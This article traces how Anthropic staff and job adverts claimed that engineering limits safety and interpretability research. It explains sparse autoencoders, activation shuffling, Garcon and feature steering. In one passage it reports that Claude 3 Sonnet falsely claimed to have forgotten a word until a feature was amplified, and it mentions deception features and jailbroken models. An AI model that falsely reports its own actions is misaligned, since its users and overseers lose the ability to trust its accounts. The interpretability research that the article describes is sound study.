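# Anthropic staff on engineering as a bottleneck for safety and interpretability research

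## What is the claim, and what kind of safety research is it about?

Anthropic is an artificial intelligence company in San Francisco that develops the Claude language models and researches AI safety, the study of how to keep AI systems from causing serious harm. Its president, Daniela Amodei, said in the Future of Life Institute's *Daniela and Dario Amodei on Anthropic* (2022) that seven people who had worked together at OpenAI, which built the language model GPT-3, started the company at the beginning of 2021. Before the end of that year, Anthropic staff were saying publicly that their safety research needed engineers more urgently than it needed researchers. Anthropic has since repeated versions of the claim in interviews and job adverts.

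The claim can be about one team at Anthropic, the whole company, or the field of AI safety. Evidence about one does not necessarily apply to the others, but people who repeat the claim often switch between them.

### Bottlenecks, engineers and researchers

A bottleneck is the input to research that would speed up progress most if there were slightly more of it. If a team comes up with 40 ideas for experiments each quarter but has the people and software to test only 10, a 41st idea just joins the 30 already waiting. An engineer whose tools let the team test 12 ideas gives it two more results. The team's bottleneck is its capacity to run experiments, even if good ideas are also hard to come by. That would change if new software let the team test all 40 ideas, because a 41st would then be worth having.

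The example assumes that the 40 ideas are about equally good. Suppose instead that only eight would produce useful results. Ten tests picked at random would include two of the eight on average, and twelve would include 2.4. Someone who could pick ten ideas that included four of the eight would double the yield without any new software. Researchers call this skill research taste, meaning judgement about which questions and experiments are worth the effort. The claim that engineering is the bottleneck therefore implies that, for now, better choices of experiment would help the team less than more capacity would.

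AI labs hire research engineers mainly to build and run the software that experiments need, and research scientists mainly to choose questions, design experiments and interpret results. People in each role often do some of the other's work, and the overlap is large at Anthropic. When Anthropic advertised for research engineers to work on alignment, which means making AI systems pursue the aims their developers intend, it sought people who could describe themselves as "both a scientist and an engineer".

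Many of the later statements concern mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out what computations a trained neural network performs. Training adjusts a very large set of numbers, called parameters, until the network does its task well. Because nobody writes the network's behaviour line by line, it can work without anyone knowing how. As the network processes an input, small units called neurons compute further numbers, called activations. Chris Olah, who leads this research at Anthropic, described one neuron in an August 2021 podcast interview, 80,000 Hours' *Chris Olah on what the hell is going on inside neural networks*. The neuron is in CLIP, an OpenAI model that matches images with captions, and it responds to the colour yellow, the written word "yellow", and the words "lemon" and "banana".

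Most neurons don't correspond to a single concept, so researchers can't understand a network by reading its neurons one at a time. A feature is a direction in a network's activations, meaning a particular pattern across many neurons, that corresponds to a recognisable concept. Networks appear to store more features than they have neurons, so a single neuron helps represent several unrelated concepts and is hard to interpret. This is called superposition, and Anthropic described it in a job advert, *Research Engineer, Interpretability*, as the problem its interpretability team had concentrated on. The size of networks adds to the difficulty. Olah said in 2021 that the largest circuit researchers had carefully understood (a circuit is a group of connected neurons that together do one job) had about 50,000 parameters, while the largest language models had hundreds of billions, which is millions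 of times more.

### Safety research as an experimental science

Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) explains most clearly why safety research is tied to engineering. It argues that rapid scientific progress needs close contact with the object of study and constant checking against "ground truth". In AI safety, that ground truth comes mostly from computational experiments, in which researchers train models and evaluate them. Anthropic argued that the range of possible AI systems, failures and remedies is too large to explore by theory alone, and that a theorist can easily focus on problems that never arise while missing ones that do. For example, researchers long assumed on theoretical grounds that neural networks might get stuck in poor solutions during training and fail to learn, while adversarial examples, inputs with small alterations that make a network fail badly, took the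 field largely by surprise.

Anthropic held that research grounded in experiments would matter most. It did not dismiss theory, and thought good experiments often make better theoretical work possible.

Anthropic gave several reasons why safety research needs large models, though it acknowledged that one can imagine a world in which experiments on small, cheap models would be enough. Large models differ in kind from small ones, and some of the most serious dangers may appear only in systems near human level. Some safety methods work only on large models, including Constitutional AI, in which an AI system guided by a written set of principles supplies much of the training feedback. Researchers also need to know how safety methods change as models grow. If large models turn out to be very dangerous, convincing evidence of that will have to come from large models.

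Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had made the point about differences in kind a year earlier with an example from arithmetic. He told the Future of Life Institute that a model with five billion parameters always failed to add three-digit numbers, while one with a hundred billion succeeded perhaps 70 or 80% of the time. Researchers who had studied only the smaller model would not have predicted the ability. He described today's models as a laboratory for problems that may be worse in later ones, and compared them to the company's computing cluster, as infrastructure that has to exist before work on the interesting safety questions can begin.

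The last step in the reasoning creates the demand for engineers. Anthropic wrote that sending questions to another company's model is not enough, because interpretability and further training require a lab to develop such models itself. Olah told 80,000 Hours in 2021 that even with full access to a large model, researchers would find that much of the usual software stops working at that size, so almost any safety project on such a model begins with building special tools.

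Olah also qualified the claim about the field by saying that not every group doing interpretability needs to train its own models, since a few organisations could train models for many people to study. He guessed that groups outside the leading projects would work one to three years behind, with academic labs furthest back. A university group that studies small, published models may well be short of something other than engineers, such as computing power or good questions.

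Anthropic's job adverts describe the way of organising research that goes with this view. The March 2026 edition of *Research Engineer, Interpretability* ends with a passage headed "How we're different", which also appeared in the earlier edition. In it, Anthropic says it believes that the AI research with the highest impact "will be big science", meaning one large team working on a few large projects rather than on "smaller and more specific puzzles". It also describes AI research as an empirical science with as much in common with physics and biology as with traditional computer science. Olah had also compared AI research to CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, and the Hubble space telescope, which no single research group could build. He thought AI was changing, painfully, from a field where a doctoral student needed little beyond the ability to think into one where experiments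 are very expensive.

So the need for engineers comes partly from the research approach Anthropic chose. A lab that had bet on mathematical theory, or on many small projects, would have run into a different bottleneck. Anthropic called mechanistic interpretability a "big, risky bet" and said it would change direction if other work looked more promising.

### Andy Jones's argument in 2021

Anthropic was trying to hire engineers before its staff put the claim in writing. In August 2021, when the company had 17 people, Olah told 80,000 Hours that the company's most urgent vacancies were two engineering jobs and a security job, rather than research posts. One engineer would keep the company's supercomputer running, and the other would work out how to split enormous models efficiently across its processors.

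Olah's case for these jobs was close to a bottleneck argument in the strict sense, since he tried to estimate what one more person would add. Researchers were running the supercomputer themselves, though they weren't experts in it, so each hour of a specialist's work would free well over an hour of theirs. The machine cost tens of millions of dollars a year and was sometimes unusable, so an engineer who made it 10% more reliable would be worth millions. These estimates were guesses, and Olah was recruiting for the jobs, but they are more specific than most of what Anthropic's staff have said on the subject.

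A general version of the argument appeared that November. Andy Jones (2021), in *[Job] AI Safety Needs Great Engineers / Engineering at Anthropic*, told a mailing list for women in machine learning about an essay with nearly the same title. Jones, an engineer at Anthropic, called the essay a "long-form pitch" for a vacancy there, so it was recruitment material, though written by someone who did the work he was describing.

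Jones began with GPT-3, which OpenAI had released in May 2020 and which did surprisingly well on an unexpectedly wide range of tasks. He argued that it might already have some of the problems people feared in later systems, and that solving them in GPT-3 might help to solve them later. He didn't claim that GPT-3 was itself a grave danger. Until then, people in AI safety could mostly only predict what might go wrong. Now they had a real, if weak, system to experiment on, and the field gained an experimental branch.

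Experiments of this kind need a lot of custom software. Jones estimated that the projects run to hundreds of thousands or millions of lines of code. Until the previous 18 months or so, few people in AI safety had put effort into learning to handle software on that scale, because the older, more theoretical work had not required it. Anthropic noticed the lack of these skills when it tried to hire.

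Jones concluded from this that, in work on large models, even the first rough version of an experiment now needed serious engineering, and a simple program of a thousand lines no longer took a researcher very far. He thought many engineers pictured a lab in which researchers write quick, rough prototypes and then hand them to engineers to tidy up. In such a lab, a shortage of engineers delays the finished product more than the discovery. If he is right that research no longer works this way, the shortage delays the testing of ideas itself, as it did for the team with 40 ideas and room for 10.

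Experiments on large models need a lot of software, whichever lab runs them. In 2021, few people in AI safety could write that software, but training or hiring could change that. Jones gave no count of unfilled posts or delayed projects, and did not compare what one more engineer would add with what one more researcher would.

He offered a few anecdotes instead. The GPT-3 paper's first two authors were engineers. Some of Anthropic's purest engineers spent weeks studying learning curves, the graphs that show how a model improves during training, and trying out variations in model design. One of its purest researchers had spent a week rewriting the protocol that programs on different machines use to call one another. The new hire who had caused the most excitement was an engineer who built computing clusters for academics as a hobby.

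The stories support Jones's statement that Anthropic had no hard line between researchers and engineers. Daniela Amodei gave the Future of Life Institute the same description a few months later, and Olah had said that although the company advertised separately for researchers and engineers, it was looking for "ML generalists", people willing to do whatever would move the research forward. But the stories also make it harder to say exactly what the claim means. If an engineer at Anthropic spends weeks working out why one model design learns faster than another, then the company was partly short of people who could do research as well as build things.

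Jones proposed a test for readers who were unsure whether to apply, which was whether they could, with a few weeks' work, add a new feature to a major machine-learning library or fix a serious bug in one. Such a library, PyTorch for example, is shared code that researchers use to build neural networks. He chose the test because it resembled the daily work he and his colleagues did. On the mailing list, where he was recruiting, Jones wrote that such contributions were "what all our research reduces to", which is an exaggeration if taken literally. The second test in the essay was whether readers could give a thoughtful answer to a question about AI and the future. Jones wanted engineers who cared about safety, so the shortage he described was partly one of motivation, and a large supply of excellent programmers with no interest in safety would not have ended it.

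Knowledge of machine learning mattered less. In replies to readers, Jones estimated that an engineer who already knew calculus, linear algebra and probability could learn enough of it in a few months of full-time work. He found that people lacked experience with numerical software and with systems that run across many machines. His survey of Anthropic's early technical staff supports the view that machine learning knowledge mattered less. Twelve of the 24 had doctorates, nine in physics, two in philosophy and one in biology. None had one in machine learning, though the company had since hired two people with doctorates in the field. He added that Anthropic was unusual and its figures would probably not generalise.

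Jones also limited his argument in ways that people who quote its headline tend to leave out. He wrote that experiments are not and should never be the whole of AI safety. He also said Anthropic would always like more researchers and operations staff, but felt the shortage of engineers most. His argument was about the company's safety work in general and did not single out interpretability.

He had less evidence about the wider field. He said several other safety organisations had told him they felt the same, and he encouraged engineers to apply to Anthropic, the safety teams at DeepMind and OpenAI, and Redwood Research, a non-profit lab. All of these did experimental work, so their agreement shows at most that the experimental part of the field was short of engineers.

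The essay also describes 2021, when Anthropic had a few dozen employees and people wrote nearly all of its software. In his interview that summer, Olah did mention language models that write code, both as one of the company's research projects and as a reason to hire someone in security who could keep them contained.

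## What have Anthropic staff and job adverts said since?

### The company and the wider field, 2021 and 2022

Anthropic found good researchers hard to hire in 2021 as well. Olah told 80,000 Hours that the company's most urgent vacancies were for engineers, but he added that outstanding engineers were rare and compared the difficulty of finding them to that of finding good machine-learning researchers. He argued for hiring engineers because of how much each would add, not because they were scarcer than researchers. He also thought candidates undervalued the work, since many saw engineering as secondary and wanted to move into research. One of the two engineering jobs he described was called "systems researcher", and whoever took it would have to work out the methods because so few organisations had run such large models.

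Daniela Amodei was the first of Anthropic's leaders to use the word "bottleneck". In early 2022, when the company had about 35 people, the Future of Life Institute asked her whom Anthropic was hiring. She put engineers first and said the company was "very bottle-necked on engineering talent right now". Like Jones, she explained that experiments need custom software. She said machine learning experience helped but wasn't essential, and that many of Anthropic's best research engineers had come from ordinary software or infrastructure jobs. She was recruiting, as Olah and Jones had been, and her claim was only about that time. She also listed vacancies in policy, operations, data visualisation and security.

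Nova DasSarma was Anthropic's lead systems architect, responsible for its computing systems and their security, when she spoke to 80,000 Hours on 31 March 2022. She said that much of machine learning consists of simple experimental ideas that take "pretty ridiculous engineering efforts" to carry out, and that she saw plenty of interesting ideas going untested because people lacked the infrastructure. In her view, the problems were fairly traditional software engineering, but much of the talent for solving them was outside AI safety, "so it becomes a bottleneck".

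DasSarma's account mixes a shortage of engineers with a shortage of computing power, though. Her example was scaling up a language model, which takes hundreds of millions of dollars' worth of computing power as well as people who can organise it efficiently. When the host, Rob Wiblin, compared this to big science projects held up by a lack of hardware, she agreed. She said university researchers didn't have the resources, and she had co-founded a non-profit, Hofvarpnir Studios, to build a computing cluster for academics working on AI safety. An engineer would add little to a university group that had nothing to run experiments on. Anthropic did have a cluster, and she said her own infrastructure work there was short of people for some tasks, and that new colleagues were about to join.

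The evidence that a lack of engineers holds back research is weaker for alignment than for interpretability, where a member of the team has said this about his own work. Olah, Amodei and DasSarma were talking about Anthropic or the field, and none of them singled out alignment research. In its advert for alignment research engineers, Anthropic asked for people who are both scientist and engineer, but did not say that a lack of them was holding the research back.

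### Bricken and Douglas in March 2024

That team member was Trenton Bricken. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel interviewed him in March 2024 for *Sholto Douglas & Trenton Bricken — How LLMs actually think*, together with Sholto Douglas, who then worked on Google's Gemini language models. Bottlenecks came up because Patel wanted to know how AI systems might speed up AI research, not because anyone was advertising a job, and Douglas could disagree as someone from another lab.

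Douglas, who spoke first, said that people have long lists of ideas and that the hard part is deciding which to pursue on poor information. Researchers usually try a change on small models and extrapolate to larger ones, but the trend doesn't always hold, and a change that helps a small model can hurt a large one. He said it is even harder to work out why an idea failed. He considered software engineering a smaller part of the difficulty, which arises mostly because code shared by many people becomes complicated and slows everyone down.

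Bricken agreed with much of this and said that his team also had a great many ideas to test and needed the skill to test them quickly. He called this skill "engineering" (the quotation marks are in the transcript) and immediately added that a lot of it is research. He described it as running an experiment, interpreting the results, trying the next thing and telling colleagues about it, while being ruthless about priorities. Only some of that is building software, and choosing what to do next and what to drop is a matter of research taste.

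Patel then asked whether the best researchers would get much more done if they had enough help with running experiments. Douglas was doubtful. If that were the limit, he asked, why couldn't Google put hundreds or thousands more people on the work, since such people certainly exist? He thought engineering limited his team less than the computing power to run experiments and taste about which experiments were the right ones.

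Bricken replied that this applied to "the Gemini team", but that his interpretability team really wanted to keep hiring talented engineers, and "that's a big bottleneck for us". Douglas agreed that more people are better, but said that organising them was a very complex problem in a company of nearly 200,000.

Bricken's claim covers only one team, which he was contrasting with a team at another company. He said "a big bottleneck", so there may be others. The two men's answers are also compatible. Gemini's developers worked at an enormous company and needed a lot of computing power to test each change, whereas Bricken had joined an interpretability team of five people about a year and a half earlier. A team that small can add engineers for some time before organising them becomes a problem.

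Douglas also guessed that ten times the computing power would make the Gemini programme perhaps five times faster. Bricken gave no similar estimate for engineers, so we can't compare the size of the two bottlenecks, or compare the effect of more engineers on interpretability with that of an additional experienced researcher.

Later in the conversation, Patel asked Bricken how the team had made important progress so quickly. Bricken credited partly luck and partly execution. He said there had been many ideas around, and the team needed to carry them out with fast feedback and careful experiments. He thought this had been his own biggest contribution, and that quite a lot of it, though not all, was engineering. Douglas said the science existed and somebody had to execute it "maniacally". Bricken agreed, but said this was also why the work wasn't all engineering. When a method failed, he would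 guess why, open up the model to see what it had learned, and try something else. If the fault was in another part of the team's code, he would often fix that too.

Bricken is an awkward example of an engineering shortage because he was a scientist who knew the relevant theory and could also write and repair the code. He came to Anthropic from graduate study in computational neuroscience, where he had worked on sparse coding, a technique for describing a signal as a combination of a few elements. His team went on to use the same technique to look for features in language models. His account supports the claim that the team had more ideas than it could test, but gives less support to the claim that it lacked software engineers with no research background.

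### Short of people, 2024 and 2025

On 30 May 2024, Wiblin of 80,000 Hours put a similar question to Nick Joseph, an Anthropic co-founder who led more than 40 people in pre-training, the stage at which a language model learns to predict the next word of a very large body of text. Pre-training has often used most of the computing power that goes into a model. Wiblin asked what stood in the way of making the models smarter, so Joseph's answer was about AI progress in general, not safety research.

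Joseph said people usually name data, computing power and algorithms as the bottlenecks. He thought of algorithms as really meaning people, because finding better ones takes a lot of researchers. Anthropic had plenty of data and computing power, so the main bottlenecks were probably "people and time". He described engineering as one step in a longer process. A researcher has an idea, spends a while building it into the company's code, then runs a series of experiments, from cheap to expensive. A simple idea might take a day and a complicated one months. Extra staff can shorten only some of this, because researchers often have to understand one result before they can design the next experiment.

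The people Joseph mentioned were researchers, and he did not say that Anthropic was short of engineers specifically. Douglas had just given a different answer about similar work at Google, putting computing power first. The two companies may have had different bottlenecks, or the two men may have categorized the same difficulties differently, since a shortage of "people" could include a shortage of people with taste.

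By May 2025 Douglas had moved to Anthropic, and Patel interviewed him and Bricken again. Bricken said the interpretability team had grown sixfold since he joined, which would make it about 30 people, but there was still "never enough capacity" to explore the obvious possibilities. He had five projects he wanted people to take on through the Anthropic Fellows Program, in which staff mentor people doing research, and he was mentoring one. He said interpretability needed more people and he didn't think there was much time.

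In 2025 Bricken repeated his point from the year before that the team had more ideas than people to test them, but this time he did not single out engineers. When Patel asked for open problems that a newcomer could tackle, Bricken suggested finding out what the known features leave unexplained, for example whether a model that someone has tricked into breaking its rules is using features the team has already identified. That work calls for a researcher who can code at least as much as for an engineer. A general shortage is weak evidence that a team lacks engineers in particular, because its members would probably feel stretched whichever kind of colleague they lacked. A team that is still short of people after growing sixfold may also be generating ideas as fast as it hires.

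Douglas described a more specific shortage of engineers, but in another area of work, performance engineering. These engineers make a model run efficiently on particular chips. He said AI labs were trying desperately to find and train enough people, and that every part of building a model was a best effort made under time pressure. Only a small pool of people could be trusted with a model's performance from end to end, he said, and he recommended the field to listeners as a good way to get hired. Performance engineering helps safety research on large models, but it also helps every commercial use of those models.

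### How the job adverts changed

Anthropic made its boldest statement on the subject in a job advert. In the version of *Research Engineer, Interpretability* online in April 2024, it described superposition as the main obstacle to understanding language models and said it had gone from an open research question to "primarily an engineering challenge". Anthropic based this on *Towards Monosemanticity*, a paper in which the team had extracted features from a small language model, and said it wanted to fill the job "now more than ever". A few weeks earlier, Bricken had said that much of what he called engineering was research. Anthropic went further in the advert by describing most of what remained of the team's central scientific problem as engineering.

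The rest of the advert softens the contrast. Anthropic wrote that it had no boundaries between engineering and research and expected all its technical staff to contribute to both. The new engineer would build infrastructure for experiments, design and run experiments, develop methods for reverse-engineering what models have learned, and help communicate the results. Someone in the job would have spent much of the week doing research. The "engineering challenge" was work for people who could do both, which is close to what Bricken described.

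By January 2026 the advert no longer included either statement. In their place, Anthropic reported that it had found millions of features in Claude Sonnet, a commercial model, and had since traced how features work together in another model, Haiku 3.5. Companies rewrite adverts for many reasons, and leaving a sentence out doesn't retract it. The team also had less need to argue that its method could be taken from a small model to a commercial one, because it had already done this.

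The duties had also changed from the earlier version, with the research engineer now expected to "implement and analyze" experiments instead of "design and run" them. The other duties were to make research run reliably at large scale, build tools for quick experimentation, and help other teams at Anthropic use interpretability to make models safer. Applicants needed at least five years' experience building software and some experience contributing to AI research.

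All four duties from 2024 still appeared word for word in Anthropic's advert for *Research Scientist, Interpretability*, which was online at the same time and included a fifth about finding and analysing new features and circuits. Anthropic asked for scientists who saw research and engineering as "two sides of the same coin", and wrote that every member of the team writes code, designs and runs experiments, and interprets results. On paper, the old principle still held for everyone, but the duty to design experiments and invent methods was now only in the scientist's advert and no longer in the engineer's.

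The word "bottleneck" first appeared in the engineer's advert in the spring of 2026, when Anthropic wrote that "engineering and infrastructure have become a bottleneck" as its research had matured. Anthropic also gave a new reason for needing engineers. The team was now applying its methods in safety audits of Anthropic's most advanced models, and those audits had deadlines. The engineer would help bring the research into the audits, where people would expect it to work reliably.

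This is the most direct statement of the claim in any of the adverts, and it covers only the interpretability team. It also describes a somewhat different problem. In 2024 engineers were supposed to help the team make a discovery, and two years later they were also supposed to help it deliver a service on time. If a method works but the software is too slow or fragile for an audit, more engineers will speed up the audit, whether or not they speed up the next discovery. The phrase "have become" is also odd, because Bricken had already called engineers a big bottleneck for the same team in 2024. It makes more sense if Anthropic was referring to the demands of larger models and regular audits.

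The job had moved further from research and no longer included running experiments. The engineer would build and maintain the systems on which other people ran them, so that researchers could work "without hitting engineering barriers". The engineer would also turn researchers' needs into engineering solutions. Anthropic now said that no research experience was required. This version comes closest to supporting the claim, taken literally, that interpretability lacked people whose main skill was building software.

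In August 2026 the interpretability team was hiring a *Software Engineer, Infrastructure, Interpretability*. The person hired would join a new infrastructure effort early and help decide what it should cover. The work included providing secure access to Anthropic's most advanced models, protecting privacy, storing very large amounts of research data, scheduling computing power, and building tools for researchers, including tools for working with AI agents. The job again required no research experience, though the engineer would work closely with the researchers and learn about the science from them.

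Anthropic argued in this advert, as Olah had in 2021, that engineers save researchers' time, though it didn't use the word "bottleneck". It told applicants that every hour of friction they removed for researchers would be "multiplied across the whole organization", and that their infrastructure would determine how quickly interpretability results reached real decisions about safety.

One duty was to help take interpretability methods "from research code to dependable audit pipelines". This is close to the division of labour that Jones told engineers in 2021 not to expect.

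## Why does studying a large model's internals take so much engineering?

Between October 2023 and May 2024, Anthropic's interpretability team went from finding features in a tiny language model to finding them in a commercial one. The later work used far more data and much larger networks, but almost the same mathematics, which fits on three lines.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

The team separates the features that superposition mixes together by training a second, simpler network called a sparse autoencoder. This network learns to rewrite activations as a combination of a few features from a long list, called a dictionary. Sparse autoencoders are one form of dictionary learning.

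A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, a given layer of the model holds a list of $D$ numbers, $x$. The first half of the autoencoder, the encoder, turns $x$ into an activity for each of $F$ features, where $F$ is usually much larger than $D$:

$$f_i(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}\left(W^{enc}_i \cdot x + b^{enc}_i\right)$$

Here $W^{enc}_i$ is a list of $D$ learned weights for feature $i$, and $b^{enc}_i$ is a learned constant. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, so a feature is either off or on to some degree. The second half, the decoder, tries to rebuild the original numbers from the features that are on:

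$$\hat{x} = b^{dec} + \sum_{i=1}^{F} f_i(x)\, W^{dec}_i$$

Each $W^{dec}_i$ is another list of $D$ weights, and it gives the direction in the network's activations that corresponds to feature $i$. Training adjusts all the weights to make the following loss as small as possible on average:

$$L = \|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_{i=1}^{F} f_i(x)\, \|W^{dec}_i\|$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is the sparsity penalty, which grows with the total activity of the features and is weighted by $\lambda$. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) used this loss in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, the paper on the commercial model. They multiplied each feature's activity by the length of its decoder direction because the autoencoder could otherwise reduce the penalty just by making the activities tiny and the directions long.

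Suppose $x$ is the pair (3, 4) and $\lambda$ is 1. A single feature pointing along (0.6, 0.8), with an activity of 5, rebuilds $x$ exactly with a penalty of 5. Two features pointing along the axes, with activities of 3 and 4, also rebuild it exactly, but the penalty is 7, so training favours the single feature. However, the penalty also makes the autoencoder underestimate that feature. Lowering its activity to 4.5 adds 0.25 of error but reduces the penalty by 0.5, so the autoencoder settles there. Researchers call this underestimation shrinkage, and Templeton and colleagues thought it significantly harmed their autoencoders.

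### Storing the activations and splitting the dictionary

*4 Lessons from Anthropic on Scaling Interpretability*, a forum summary of a discussion among Anthropic researchers, contrasts this simple mathematics with the infrastructure it needs. An autoencoder for a small model runs on one GPU, the kind of chip labs use to train neural networks, but engineers have to spread an autoencoder for a commercial model over many GPUs.

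Anthropic doesn't publish Claude's dimensions, so this example uses a hypothetical large model. Suppose each token has 4,096 activations at one layer, and each activation takes up 2 bytes. One token then needs 8,192 bytes, and 10 billion tokens need about 82 terabytes. Saving the activations of 40 such layers would take about 3,300 terabytes.

The dictionary is large too. Each feature needs 4,096 encoder weights and 4,096 decoder weights, so 34 million features need about 279 billion weights. At 2 bytes each, these weights occupy 557 gigabytes and need at least seven chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each. Training needs more memory because Adam, the standard procedure that Anthropic used to adjust the weights, keeps two running averages for every weight. If those also take 2 bytes each, the minimum rises to 21 chips.

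The small model in *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) was far easier to handle. The table compares its largest dictionary with the illustration, assuming 2 bytes per number for both.

| | One-layer model, 2023 | Illustrative large model |
|---|---|---|
| Activations per token | 512 | 4,096 |
| Tokens sampled | 8 billion | 10 billion |
| Storage for activations | 8 terabytes | 82 terabytes |
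| Features in the dictionary | 131,072 | 34 million |
| Weights in the autoencoder | 134 million | 279 billion |
| Memory for the weights | 0.27 gigabytes | 557 gigabytes |

If the autoencoder is split over several chips and each holds a share of the features, each chip can compute only part of the reconstruction $\hat{x}$. At every training step, the chips have to add their parts together before they can compute the error. A slow connection between them leaves expensive hardware idle.

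### Shuffling 100 terabytes

The whole dataset of activations also has to be shuffled before training, so that every batch contains a mixture of subjects. A model processes a document from beginning to end, so neighbouring activations tend to be about the same subject. Anthropic trained its autoencoders on batches of a few thousand activations. Without shuffling, a batch might come from two or three articles, and each training step would pull the dictionary towards their subjects.

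Data is easy to shuffle when it fits in a computer's memory, but Anthropic's didn't, as the company explained in its June 2024 post *The engineering challenges of scaling interpretability*. The team had 100 terabytes to shuffle, according to *Enterprise AI Analysis*, a summary of the post by the consultancy OwnYourAI.com. At first the team reread the entire dataset for each chunk of shuffled output. This eventually took days, and the team then switched to shuffling in several passes.

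Suppose the machine has 1 terabyte of memory. With the first method, it produces the output in 100 chunks and has to read all 100 terabytes for each one. With the second, it reads the data once and sends each activation to one of 200 buckets on disk, chosen at random. Each bucket ends up with about half a terabyte, which fits in memory. The machine then reads the buckets one at a time, shuffles each and writes it out. It has read everything twice instead of 100 times, and the result is just as random.

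The team also had to find out what each feature meant, which it did mainly by looking at the texts that activated the feature most. The consultancy's summary describes a similar pipeline for this that searched 100 million data points for examples of millions of features. Anthropic's advert for interpretability engineers listed a pipeline to collect and shuffle "petabytes of transformer activations" as a typical project. These tasks fit Nova DasSarma's 2022 description of the work as fairly traditional software engineering, since the shuffle would be familiar to an engineer who had built large databases, even one who didn't know what a feature was.

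### Garcon and steering

Researchers also need a way to examine a model while it runs. With a small model, they can do this from a notebook, an interactive page for writing and running code. In *Garcon*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) explained that this stops working once a model is too big for one computer, and described the tool Anthropic built instead.

To start a Garcon server, a researcher gives the location of a stored model, and the software works out how many chips the model needs. The researcher can then attach a short piece of code to a named point inside the model, to save the numbers there or change them as the model runs. For example, the researcher can set one neuron to zero and compare the model's output before and after, which helps show what the neuron does. The researcher's code runs next to the model because the data is so large. Garcon can find the ten texts that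 most activate each neuron by running millions of texts through the model and keeping only the current top ten, which is orders of magnitude faster than sending every activation back to the researcher.

Garcon was only about 1,000 lines long, but it relied heavily on Anthropic's existing software for running models across many machines. A month earlier, Andy Jones had written that a researcher could no longer get very far with a simple program of that length, and the same would have been true of Garcon without that software. The team came to use Garcon for nearly all its interpretability work, including on small models, because researchers got their first graph sooner when the model was already loaded on a server.

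After leaving Anthropic's interpretability team to do independent research, Neel Nanda found the public tools for studying a model's internals so frustrating that he wrote his own, TransformerLens, taking its core features from Anthropic's tool Garcon. But he also told newcomers that they could work on many important open problems with a small model in a notebook and without much computing power. Much of the field's research therefore didn't need Anthropic's infrastructure.

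Once the team has a dictionary, it can use similar software for steering, which means changing a feature's activity while the model generates text. The software splits the activations at one layer into the autoencoder's reconstruction and the remaining error. It sets the chosen feature to a fixed value in the reconstruction, adds the error back unchanged, and runs the later layers on the result. It repeats this for every token. Andy Jones extended the team's software to record and inject activations, and colleagues built a steering interface and then made it faster.

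Steering tests whether a feature affects what the model writes. A feature might be active whenever a text mentions the Golden Gate Bridge and still have no effect on the output. When Templeton and colleagues steered Claude by raising the bridge feature to ten times its highest normal value, Claude began to describe itself as the bridge. Anthropic made a version available to the public for 24 hours, and according to the company's *Interpretability info sheet*, that version brought up the bridge in response to almost any query.

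### From one layer to Claude 3 Sonnet

Anthropic's researchers made several scientific choices before they had anything to scale up. They first tried to build language models without superposition, but single neurons still responded to several unrelated concepts. They also tried more powerful forms of dictionary learning. Bricken and colleagues settled on the sparse autoencoder partly because it could handle very large datasets, and partly because they feared a stronger method might find patterns the model itself couldn't use.

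"Towards Monosemanticity" tested dictionary learning on a language model with one layer and 512 neurons, using dictionaries of between 512 and 131,072 features. The paper examined one dictionary of 4,096 features in detail and argued that its typical feature was interpretable. More training data made the features seem sharper. Nobody knew yet whether the method would work on a large model.

Eight months later, Templeton and colleagues reported that it did. They trained three dictionaries, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features, on activations from the middle of Claude 3 Sonnet, Anthropic's medium-sized commercial model. Fewer than 300 features were active on the average token, and they accounted for at least 65% of the variation in the activations.

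Some of the features were quite abstract. The Golden Gate Bridge feature responded to the bridge in several languages and in pictures, although the team had trained the dictionary only on text. Another feature responded to bugs in three programming languages but not to spelling mistakes in English prose. When the researchers turned this feature up, the model produced a false error message for code that worked. When they turned it down, the model predicted the output that faulty code would have produced without the bug. In a test more relevant to safety, they asked the model to forget a word, and it falsely replied that it had. When they turned up a feature for inner conflict, it revealed the word and said that it couldn't forget things.

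The researchers warned against reading much into this. A feature for deception doesn't show that a model deceives anyone, since a model has to represent lying to understand a story about a liar. The dictionaries were also incomplete. In the largest, 65% of the features never became active in a sample of 10 million tokens, which left about 12 million in use. Sonnet could list every London borough, but the researchers found features for only about 60% of them.

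Rare concepts needed larger dictionaries. The team estimated that finding a feature for something mentioned once in a billion tokens would take a dictionary with about a billion working features. At an illustrative width of 4,096, the weights alone would take up 16 terabytes, enough to fill the memory of more than 200 chips. Templeton and colleagues thought that extracting every feature from every layer would take much more computing power than training Claude had taken, and that the field would have to find far more efficient algorithms. Better engineering can reduce the computing power each run needs, but finding a new algorithm is mostly research.

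### Had superposition become an engineering problem?

The team's advert in April 2024 said that it had. The results on Sonnet a few weeks later support the advert in one respect, because the encoder, the decoder and the two-part loss were nearly the same as in 2023. In the April edition of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), the team thought its most important change was including the length of the decoder directions in the penalty. The team had also found that the loss fell predictably with more computing power, so it could plan large runs from small ones. *Scaling Monosemanticity* gives much of the credit to people who built infrastructure, such as the shuffle and a system for managing experiments with many dependent jobs.

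The training method needed work as well as the infrastructure. Large dictionaries trained with the 2023 recipe often had a higher loss, many inactive features or many near-duplicates. The team fixed this by running many experiments on the method. This was the mixture of engineering and research that Trenton Bricken had described to Dwarkesh Patel.

A bigger difficulty for the advert's claim is that nobody had an agreed way to measure how good a dictionary was. Engineers can work to lower a number, but someone still has to judge whether the lower number means a better dictionary. Bricken and colleagues searched for a measure for some time in 2023 and found nothing satisfactory. A year later, Templeton and colleagues were still using the loss as a stand-in for what they wanted, features that people could interpret. They had tried a different sparsity penalty, based on the tanh function, which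 improved their measures but made the features harder to interpret, and they didn't know why. By January 2025 they were using a tanh penalty in a revised recipe published in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025).

The names that researchers give features are open to doubt for a similar reason. In *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, Robert AIZI pointed out that the names come from the texts that activate a feature most strongly, and estimated by eye from a graph in the paper that under 10% of the Golden Gate Bridge feature's activations had to do with the bridge. Templeton and colleagues had already acknowledged that weak activations were less specific, and argued that strong ones have the most effect on the model's behaviour. That is a reasonable defence of using features to steer a model, but it is less helpful to an auditor who wants to treat any activity in a feature as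 a warning.

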